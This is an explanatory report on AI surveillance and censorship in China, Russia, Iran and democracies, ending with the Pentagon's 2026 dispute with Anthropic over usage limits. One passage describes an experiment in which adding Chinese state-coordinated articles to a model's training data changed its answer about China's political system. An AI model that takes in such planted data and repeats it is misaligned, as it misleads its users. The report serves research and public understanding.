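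Investigators matched some of the user's claims to public evidence. For example, the user described a campaign to spread false news of the dissident Jie Lijian's death, and fake obituaries and pictures of a gravestone had appeared online in 2023. Other claims remain unconfirmed, including an account of officers making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord, much as the Stasi did without AI.

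These operations often reached few people. Videos from a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi had at most four views when OpenAI checked. But harassment can work even if only the victim sees it.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send alerts. ChatGPT gave only general advice on storing data. The users' language suggested links to the police, but OpenAI couldn't establish which organisation they worked for.

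Reports like these miss most of the relevant activity, because OpenAI cannot see what a police force does with DeepSeek on its own computers. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in presenting American AI as the democratic alternative. Anthropic's best-known report on China, from November 2025, describes a state-sponsored group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations for espionage, not domestic repression.

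### Censorship on Chinese platforms

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, which has created a market for censorship software. Tencent and Baidu sell systems that scan text, images, audio and video, block obvious violations and send doubtful cases to human reviewers, so smaller companies don't have to build their own.

People still do part of the work of censorship. Ryan and colleagues studied 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found that companies were hiring reviewers, most often for about $420 to $840 a month. Employers wanted "political acumen" because software struggles with satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the Communist Party forbids. The reviewers also correct the software's mistakes, which helps train it to replace them.

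The software is weakest in minority languages, which have too few speakers to interest private companies. The state is paying to close this gap. A national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and says it wants to build a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion. The laboratory also plans to cover countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. These are research goals and don't show that anyone is already using such a platform abroad.

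### How censorship gets into Chinese models

The state also censors the output of AI models. A national standard issued in 2025 requires developers to test a model on questions from 31 risk categories. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, such as those that invite subversion. It must also refuse fewer than 5% of acceptable questions, so a model that refuses everything fails. A related set of test questions lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

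Developers can meet these rules by removing forbidden material from the training data, training the finished model to avoid certain answers, or adding a filter that blocks questions and replies. The first two methods change the model's weights, so their effects remain when somebody downloads the model, while the filter stays with the company that runs the service.

Ryan and colleagues tested how much each stage matters by asking models to describe politically sensitive images, such as photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. They ran Alibaba's Qwen3 VL through both Alibaba's international service and an American host.

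| Where Qwen ran | Language of the request | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's service | English or Chinese | Under 30% |
| American host | English | 98% |
| American host | Simplified Chinese | 80% |
| American host | Traditional Chinese | 65% |

Most of Qwen's refusals therefore came from Alibaba's filter, but some seem to come from the model itself. The filter was also crude. On Alibaba's service, Qwen refused 15% of a set of images that mostly showed protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches, while on the American host it answered all of them. Z.ai's GLM refused many images on Z.ai's own service and almost none on an American one.

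Refusal rates don't capture subtler distortions. Even when run on American computers, the Chinese models tended to leave out words such as "crackdown" when describing Tiananmen. When Baidu's Ernie was shown a photograph of a protest by the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong and asked about it in English, its answer mentioned the government's persecution of the group. When the question was in Simplified Chinese, the answer included a warning to "consciously resist the infiltration of cults".

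Software can easily miss such differences. Qwen described a graph of infant deaths during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign, in English and Chinese. The English answer blamed government policies for millions of deaths, while the Chinese one emphasised famine and medical shortages. An automated comparison scored the difference at only 0.08, on a scale where 0 means nearly identical.

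Some omissions have causes other than censorship. DeepSeek's VL2 was a weaker model and may not have recognised some of the images. ChatGPT also gave more guarded answers than Google's Gemini. The large differences between languages and hosts are better evidence of political control than any single evasive answer.

### Russia: protesters and draft evaders

Court files document Russia's use of face recognition unusually well. In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that the technology played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police used Moscow's cameras to identify people after demonstrations, and stopped known activists in the metro before they could reach new protests.

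In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. In August 2019 he had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on social media, identified him and arrested him at a metro station a week later. A Russian court fined him for not giving notice of a one-man demonstration. He had no direct proof that police had used face recognition, but the European court accepted that they had, partly because the Russian government did not deny it.

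The evidence on draft evaders is weaker. Men reported that police stopped them in the metro during the mobilisation of autumn 2022, and in April 2023 Moscow's chief military recruiter said that the city would use its cameras to find conscripts. There are no reliable figures for how many men the cameras caught.

Russia has also made some penalties for draft evasion automatic, though this depends more on a good database than on AI. Under a law of April 2023, a man who receives an electronic summons can't leave the country until he reports. If he does not appear within 20 days, he can also lose the right to drive, borrow money or register property.

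### Iran: enforcing the dress code

Iran's government has made large claims about using AI to enforce its rule that women cover their hair. In September 2022 the head of the agency that promotes public virtue said it would use face recognition to identify women who broke the rule. In April 2023 police announced that they would use cameras to find women breaking the rule in public places and cars.

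The best-documented method identifies the car rather than the unveiled woman in it, so the warning goes to the car's owner, who may not have been there. According to police figures reported by Amnesty International, police sent almost a million of these warnings and confiscated 2,000 vehicles in the two months from mid-April 2023.

In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that police and approved members of the public in Iran could use a phone app called Nazer to report unveiled women in vehicles, including taxis and ambulances. The app alerted the police and could trigger a message to the vehicle's owner. The mission also reported drones watching for uncovered women, and face recognition at the entrance to a university in Tehran. The mission has not shown that Iran can recognise unveiled women by their faces across a whole city. The threat of recognition may still change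 women's behaviour, because they can't tell whether a camera in the street recognises them.

### Who sells surveillance technology, and to whom

China is the largest exporter of face recognition, but companies in many other countries also sell it. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Chinese suppliers often offered cheap loans with their equipment, which helped poorer governments buy systems they could not otherwise afford.

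Ecuador used Chinese loans to build a national emergency network of cameras, made largely by Huawei and another Chinese company. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that the footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency. Uganda bought a $126 million camera system from Huawei, and in 2020 police said it had helped them find suspects after protests. *The Wall Street Journal* alleged that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan officials read the messages of an opposition leader, Bobi Wine. Huawei denied the allegation.

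In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues examined which governments buy Chinese face recognition systems. Their data included 201 Chinese export deals and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import the technology from China, especially in years of unrest. Neither American AI exports nor China's exports of other advanced technologies showed this bias towards autocracies.

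Some governments appear to buy Chinese face recognition to deal with unrest. They may want the cameras for their own reasons, so the purchases don't show that the Chinese government is pushing its political system on them. Counting deals also gives a small trial the same weight as a national network.

Western companies have supplied China's police too. The American company Thermo Fisher sold DNA sequencers to police in Xinjiang while they were collecting samples from millions of residents, and announced in February 2019 that it would stop those sales. In 2020 Amnesty reported that the French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had won a contract in 2015 to supply face recognition to Shanghai's police. It also found that the Dutch company Noldus had sold software for reading emotions to Chinese institutions, including some linked to the police. In 2025 the Associated Press used leaked emails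 and other documents to report that IBM, Dell and other American companies had sold technology used in Chinese policing. Several of them said they had obeyed the law.

American companies also make components for other countries' systems. Reuters found that Moscow's face recognition had run on chips from Nvidia and Intel. Both companies said they had stopped shipments to Russia in 2022.

Israeli companies are better known for getting into phones and networks than for face recognition, but the data they extract can be used for the same kind of analysis. Hong Kong police used tools from Cellebrite on the phones of arrested protesters, and the company said in 2020 that it would stop selling there. According to documents that Reuters reported in 2023, another Israeli company, Cognyte, won a tender to supply interception software to Myanmar's state telecoms company shortly before the February 2021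 military coup. Israel requires licences for such exports and had said that it stopped defence sales to Myanmar after a 2017 court ruling. The documents do not show whether Cognyte delivered the system or whether the military used it.

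## Whether AI surveillance keeps authoritarian governments in power

Police buy the most surveillance equipment where they expect trouble. A city with many cameras may therefore have more protests than a city with few, even if the cameras work. Two studies of China account for this better than most. They suggest that surveillance reduces local unrest and leads to more arrests of dissidents, but neither shows that it has kept a government in power. Other researchers think surveillance could endanger a government by giving its ruler misleading information.

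### Face recognition and local protests

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats across China from 2014 to 2020 with records of government purchases. They counted how often security agencies in each prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings, bought face recognition technology.

The researchers first checked whether unrest leads police to buy more AI surveillance technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), police signed about 0.2 standard deviations more contracts for the technology in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so police were probably reacting to it.

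A factory closure could still both cause unrest and change police budgets, so the researchers also used the weather. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city protest too, but it has no obvious effect on what software the police buy. When the researchers counted only the unrest that local weather predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

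The weather also provided a test of whether face recognition reduces unrest. Where police had bought an average amount of it, one standard deviation of protest-friendly weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had bought one standard deviation more than average, the same weather raised unrest by about 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought a lot of both face recognition and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone had no clear effect.

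After buying face recognition, police forces hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs. This fits Anthropic's prediction that AI will reduce the number of people a government needs for repression.

Unlike the weather, police purchases aren't random, and a force that buys a lot of face recognition may also be better at stopping protests in other ways. Beraja and colleagues found that AI bought by agencies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools, did not clearly weaken the link between weather and unrest. Past unrest didn't weaken it either, and the main result survived an adjustment for police hiring. But that result is imprecise, and in two of the four versions it misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also depends on news reports, so if police with better surveillance keep more protests out of the news, the true reduction in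 unrest is smaller than the measured one.

### What police contracts do for AI companies

*AI-tocracy* provides a counterexample to the old argument that dictatorships fall behind in technology because inventors fear that the state will seize what they build, and rulers fear the changes it might bring. A face recognition company released about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49%, within two years of its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers.

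Any government contract might help a company, so the researchers also compared the police suppliers with companies whose first contract in such a prefecture came from a buyer outside public security. The police suppliers still released four to ten more products, depending on the method, although the lowest estimate could be due to chance. They were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large difference in an industry where few companies export. Data may be part of the reason, because a police contract can give a company access to a huge number of faces, and software trained on them can also recognise shoppers.

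An autocracy can therefore keep up in at least some kinds of AI, and its spending on repression can even fund progress. But face recognition suits a police state unusually well, because the police both hold the data and buy the product. Language models, by contrast, learn mainly from text, which the state censors. The study also counts products, most of which were small advances, and it can't show whether the contracts drew engineers away from other kinds of AI. Chinese labs are also only months behind American ones in language models, but police contracts for face recognition probably explain little of that.

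### Arrests in place of welfare

A ruler who can't tell determined opponents from the merely dissatisfied has to spend money on everyone, for example through welfare, to keep the dissatisfied from joining a revolt. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that once surveillance lets the police identify the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper than spending on everyone.

Xu tested the idea using China's Golden Shield Project. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system alerted the police at home, who could stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras. Some places completed the systems before others, so Xu could compare how spending and arrests changed in counties with and without them.

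| | Difference in counties with the system |
|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts (first phase) | 4% to 12% higher |
| Political prisoners (second phase) | About 0.1 more per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13 |
| Hospital beds (second phase) | 2% lower |
| Grain production (second phase) | 5% lower |

After the first phase, counties with the system spent about 29 million yuan a year more on security and 31 million yuan a year less on welfare than the comparison suggests they would have without it. Their welfare spending still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere.

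Past arrests did not predict which counties got cameras early, which makes it more likely that the cameras caused the extra arrests. But Xu did not measure whether the arrests reduced protests, and much of the system consisted of ordinary databases rather than AI. By 2017, the counties that got cameras early and the other counties were arresting similar numbers of people. Xu suggests that police may already have caught most dissidents, or that citizens had learned to hide. The other counties may also have bought cameras.

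### What people say under surveillance

When people are afraid, polls exaggerate their support for the government. Researchers can estimate the exaggeration with a list experiment, in which half the participants see a list of harmless statements and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government." Participants say only how many statements they agree with. If the average is 2.0 for the shorter list and 2.6 for the longer one, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to say whether they do. In a Chinese online survey published in 2019, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points.

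This makes polls about surveillance hard to interpret. When Genia Kostka and colleagues surveyed people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States, Chinese respondents were the most willing to accept face recognition. Many may sincerely value it for safety or convenience, but if Chinese respondents overstated their support by 25 points, that could account for much of the difference between countries.

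Support may also depend on people knowing little about the surveillance. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka point out that authoritarian governments conceal much of their digital surveillance and censorship, and that propaganda makes it seem normal. They used a survey experiment and 50 interviews to study how people feel when they learn more about it, which, as the title suggests, can be upsetting. Surveillance deters people only if they know that someone may be watching, but they may resent it more as they learn more about it.

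Deterrence can also wear off. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more carefully, because they watch themselves and each other, but that the effect weakens as people get used to surveillance and reconsider the risk of breaking the rules. A study that measures behaviour soon after cameras are installed could therefore overestimate their lasting effect.

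### How bad data could mislead a ruler

A government may not notice that people are ready to revolt if they hide their views from it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI could make this old problem worse. They say that officials falsify politically important figures because their careers depend on those figures, and that software trained on the figures repeats the errors. They add that dictatorships have fewer critics who can expose such mistakes. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, later called these arguments "plausibility claims" because the essay had not tested them.

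*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a case of manipulated data. During the pandemic, China's health apps gave people a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine them to their homes. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest over a banking scandal. The false codes may have kept some protesters away, but anyone in Beijing who relied on them would have seen a risk of infection instead of a political grievance.

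Censorship can also weaken the software used to censor. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem", meaning that the more a government represses people, the less useful information its AI has to learn from. Yang tested this with 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a Chinese company's own model for detecting politically sensitive content. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that the model's accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased, and fell further in crises, when people said what they had previously kept to themselves.

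Farrell explains that adding more censored posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) warns that open debate in democracies can thus help train tools of repression abroad. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) describes the reverse influence, in which censorship has shaped Wikipedia text that developers around the world use to train language models.

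A ruler who consults a chatbot might also get flattering answers. In an experiment described in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, researchers added Chinese state-coordinated articles to a model's training data. The model's answer to a question in Chinese then changed from describing China as an autocracy to describing it as a democracy. Recently added text has an unusually strong influence on a model, so the same articles would probably have less effect in ordinary training.

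*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes losing power later worse for him. He therefore chooses advisers for loyalty rather than competence, which leaves him with worse information and makes a disastrous decision more likely. If surveillance works in the same way, it could protect a ruler from protesters while increasing the risk of a failed war or an economic collapse.

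### Whether better data would solve the problem

To arrest a known organiser, the police need that person's location, which a phone can reveal even if its owner never says anything honest online. Xu's results and Yang's are compatible because a government can get better at catching people it already suspects and still fail to predict when everyone else will revolt.

Data on behaviour might help with prediction too, because people can hide an opinion more easily than a large bank withdrawal or a walk to the main square. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Roberts told Truex that AI could also reduce a ruler's dependence on officials who have their own interests.

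Newer models may also need less local data, since Yang's Twitter result suggests that they can learn what dissent looks like from people abroad. Chinese models already seem to have learned some of this. Qwen described most politically sensitive images when it ran without Alibaba's filter, and a police force could run it without the filter too.

These improvements would not completely solve the problem. A crowd outside a bank may be queueing or protesting, and location data alone can't show which. Officials can still falsify records. Jennifer Pan, whom Truex also interviewed, thinks nobody knows whether AI will make it easier to sort through information, because AI also produces so much more of it.

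Anastasopoulos and Lian go further, arguing that no amount of computing power can overcome the false alarms that come from searching for rare dissidents. This claim is too strong, because a low enough error rate would keep false alarms manageable even when dissidents are rare. It is unclear whether AI can become that accurate while people are trying to evade it.

Researchers could test this by training three models on data from before a wave of protests, such as the one against China's covid restrictions in November 2022. The first would be trained only on censored posts, the second on foreign posts as well, and the third on all of these plus records of movement and spending. If the third were much better at predicting which cities would have protests, behavioural data would have solved much of the problem. If all three failed, the sceptics would have a stronger case. Governments hold most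 of the necessary data, so outsiders might have to rely on phone location records from private companies.

### From quieter streets to a secure government

Neither *AI-tocracy* nor Xu's study can show that surveillance keeps a government in power, because all the places they compare have the same national government. Preventing protests also addresses only one threat to a ruler. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that coups removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and popular uprisings about a tenth. Xu suggests that surveillance could make coups less likely too, because a ruler who stops protests early depends less on soldiers, but the study doesn't test this.

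The results may not apply to the countries that buy Chinese cameras. China has detailed population databases, many police officers and its own AI companies. A poorer government could buy the same cameras but lack the records to identify people or the staff to follow up on alerts. Xu also limits the theory to stable dictatorships that don't depend on income such as oil money. A government with plenty of oil might increase repression without spending less on welfare.

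Even in China, surveillance did not prevent the protests of November 2022, when people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped many of its covid restrictions on December 7, giving the protesters much of what they wanted. It also detained some of them, and surveillance may have helped the police find them afterwards.

In Iran, cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, that may have killed more than 30,000 people. The protests might have been larger without the cameras, but the government still needed thousands of people willing to shoot protesters.

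## AI surveillance in democracies and the limits set on it

Police in democracies use many of the same tools as police in China, Russia and Iran, but people can challenge this in court and vote out the politicians in charge. The European Union bans some uses of face recognition, Britain leaves most of the rules to police policy, and the United States has no federal statute specifically about police face recognition. In 2026 an American AI company tried to set its own limits on surveillance, and the US government retaliated.

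### Face recognition in American immigration enforcement

US immigration agents can point a phone at someone in the street and search government databases for that person's face. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents have used the app, Mobile Fortify, on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. A WIRED investigation, excerpted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, cites an estimate of more than 100,000 uses. A second app lets some local police scan a face and shows them whether to contact Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or let the person go.

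By law, immigration agents need no warrant to question people they believe to be foreigners about their right to be in the country. Congress has not set rules for using face recognition in those encounters, so the limits come mainly from the Constitution and the Department of Homeland Security's own policies. WIRED found that the department abandoned some of its privacy rules before it approved the agents' face recognition app. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, points out that people cannot opt out and that the department keeps their data for 15 years, even if they are citizens.

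404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a raid in which the app gave two wrong names for the same detained woman. Identity documents could expose such a mistake, but Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that a match was "definitive". According to Common Dreams, he added that an officer could ignore even a birth certificate. Customs and Border Protection, which developed the app, checks other documents when a match is in doubt.

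ICE also uses software to decide where to send its agents. Palantir's Elite tool combines data from several sources and maps where possible targets live. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes testimony that agents went to areas the tool had highlighted, checked vehicles, matched faces and detained people. One officer said the tool offered only probabilities. Xinjiang's platform also directed officials to people it had picked out from combined records, but in Oregon detainees could sue and their lawyers could question the officers. In February 2026 the judge barred agents from making arrests in Oregon without a warrant unless the person was likely to escape before they could get one.

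### Number plates and purchased data

American police also share large networks of number-plate readers. Flock Safety, the best-known supplier, says it serves more than 5,000 communities. A police force can often search cameras far outside its own area. In May 2025 a Texas officer searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records released later showed that officers had opened a "death investigation" into the foetus.

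License plate readers also make mistakes. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a Black family, including children, at gunpoint because a reader had linked their car to a stolen motorcycle from another state that had the same plate number. The city later paid them $1.9 million.

Anyone can see a number plate, so police generally don't need a warrant to record one. But a long series of sightings can reveal much more than a single one. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past phone locations from a phone company. Two drivers in Norfolk, Virginia, argued that the city's 176 plate readers had a similar effect. The cameras had recorded one driver 526 times in about four and a half months. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2025 but ruled for the city in January 2026. The judge found that the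 cameras did not capture enough of the drivers' movements, so a denser network might lead to a different result.

The government can avoid the warrant requirement by buying data. Phone apps collect location records, and brokers sell them to advertisers and government agencies. A 1986 law limits when phone and internet companies can give customer records to the government, but it generally doesn't cover a broker that bought similar records elsewhere. Agencies argue that *Carpenter* doesn't apply either, because they are buying data that anyone could buy rather than forcing a company to hand it over. The National Security Agency has acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet use without a warrant. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on it.

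AI makes purchased data more revealing. A location file might contain only phone numbers or advertising codes, but software can infer where each person lives from where their phone is at night, and where they work from where it is on weekdays. American law restricts how agencies collect data much more than how they analyse data they already hold, so an agency could profile millions of people using records it obtained legally. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* cites a report that the app, Mobile Fortify, may soon draw on data from commercial brokers too.

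### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras in public places to compare passing faces with a watchlist. Between September 2024 and September 2025 the force scanned about 3.1 million faces and received 2,077 alerts. It counted ten of the alerts as false and made 962 arrests. Its threshold for declaring a match therefore seems strict enough to avoid the many false alerts that can occur when few of the people scanned are on the watchlist. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which is worrying, although ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely.

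In February 2024, the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photo of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court.

In April 2026 the High Court rejected their claim. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the policy allows live face recognition in three situations:

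- at hotspots for crime or missing people
- to protect major events and important sites
- where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present

Officers must assess whether each deployment is proportionate, including whether it might discourage lawful protest. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of any face that doesn't match. The judges thought these rules were much clearer than those of the South Wales Police, whose policy an appeal court had found unlawful in 2020.

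The decision addressed a narrow challenge. Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion. They did not argue that scanning millions of people was disproportionate, or bring a separate discrimination claim. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that the case was set to go to appeal.

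British police wrote the policy that governs their use of live face recognition, and they can change it. The legal basis for that use is a mixture of general police powers, human rights law and data protection law, as no statute deals specifically with the technology. The government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025.

### What the EU bans and what it allows

The EU's AI Act has banned several kinds of biometric surveillance since February 2025. Biometric systems identify or classify people by physical or behavioural features, such as their face or the way they walk.

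| Banned use | Main exceptions |
|---|---|
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage to build a recognition database | None |
| Inferring race, political views, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Some sorting of lawfully acquired data, including by police |
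| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |

Even for a permitted purpose, police can use live identification only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They must look for a specific person, assess the effect on fundamental rights, and get approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency they can start before getting approval, but must request it within 24 hours and delete the data if it is refused. The rules don't apply in Britain, which has left the EU, but they would probably prohibit much of London's routine scanning at crime hotspots.

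The largest gap in the EU AI Act is identification from recorded footage. The Act classifies this as high-risk instead of banning it, and lawmakers have delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027. Police can therefore film a demonstration and identify the participants later, subject to other laws. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned Pride events. Critics said this violated the Act, but that depends partly on whether the identification counts as live.

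The Act also exempts national security, and its preamble says police don't need advance authorisation to identify someone who won't or can't prove their identity during a check. An app like Mobile Fortify might therefore be legal in some encounters. But European police would still need a legal basis to keep and analyse the data, even if they bought it from a broker.

### The case for these tools and the civil-liberties reply

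Supporters of face recognition can point to people the police would otherwise probably have missed. In January 2025 a London camera identified a registered sex offender who was with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. Plate readers helped American police trace the car of the man suspected of killing two students at Brown University in December 2025. Customs and Border Protection says it has used face comparison to catch more than 2,000 travellers using someone else's documents.

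Successful cases don't show how many crimes the tools prevent, because police might have made some of the arrests anyway. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that police use of face recognition was associated with less violent crime. This is better evidence than a count of arrests, but cities that adopted the technology early may have improved their policing in other ways.

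Supporters usually propose safeguards: narrow watchlists, approval by senior officers, rapid deletion, and a rule that an alert is only a reason to investigate. London has most of these. Governments could also require warrants for long location histories and audit every search of a license plate database.

Civil-liberties groups reply that an accurate system can be just as harmful as an inaccurate one. A coalition led by EPIC argues in a letter that ICE's app would be just as disturbing if it never made a mistake, because agents can use a person's face to find their vehicles, addresses and phone numbers. Carlo told the High Court that people may avoid protests if police scan the crowd. Critics also doubt that safeguards will last, and WIRED's finding about the department's privacy rules supports that doubt.

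Supporters of AI surveillance can find a better example in the London police's record, and critics can find one in ICE's. Both agencies use face recognition on people in the street. The London police delete the data of people who don't match, while ICE keeps data for 15 years and may trust a match over a birth certificate. Rules can therefore make a large difference, but a later government could relax London's rules without needing new cameras.

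### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Companies that supply AI can also limit how it is used. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

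That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and on lethal weapons controlled without people. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons, and it argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was "not written to address".

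The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. But much of what Anthropic feared may be legal, including the analysis of purchased data. The department also objected to letting a supplier decide. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the department call the company in real time to request an exception. A military could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, said a supplier should not have a "private veto" over lawful operations (AFPI).

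On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

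Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, which undermined the claim that the company might sabotage military operations.

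The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, voting two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority saw the case as a dispute over an essential contract term, not a punishment for Anthropic's views on regulation. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had sometimes blocked government users' requests. In the best-documented case, however, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the version for national security work.

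On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse argued on November 20 that the court would probably agree (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), and the case was still open at the start of December. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Michael told reporters that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

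### What Anthropic's rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of Trump's order. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said its filters, its staff and existing law would prevent mass surveillance. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause on March 2. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the clause prohibits domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, and the NSA would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

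This clause appears to address the main gap that worried Anthropic, but its published wording covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance, so the department might still analyse Americans' data that it collected while pursuing a foreign target. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof that the limits would work. The contracts Biddle later obtained through a lawsuit included one for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but many of the documents were heavily redacted.

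Google's reported terms look weaker. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* describes a contract for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, which seems to allow such surveillance with oversight. Google must also adjust its safety filters at the government's request. By May, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar language about lawful use, and Fortune (2026) reported that only Anthropic had refused.

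Competition weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because a buyer with several good suppliers can replace any that refuses its terms, and the suppliers know this. Hegseth told the company in February that he had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised the same concerns. Michael later said that relying on one model had been a mistake, and that the department needed several because the leader might change every month.

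It is harder to tell how much competition weakened the rivals' own limits. Companies that signed after February had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, a much greater threat than losing one contract. They may also have agreed with the Pentagon that elected officials should decide how to use AI in war. OpenAI strengthened its terms after public criticism, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

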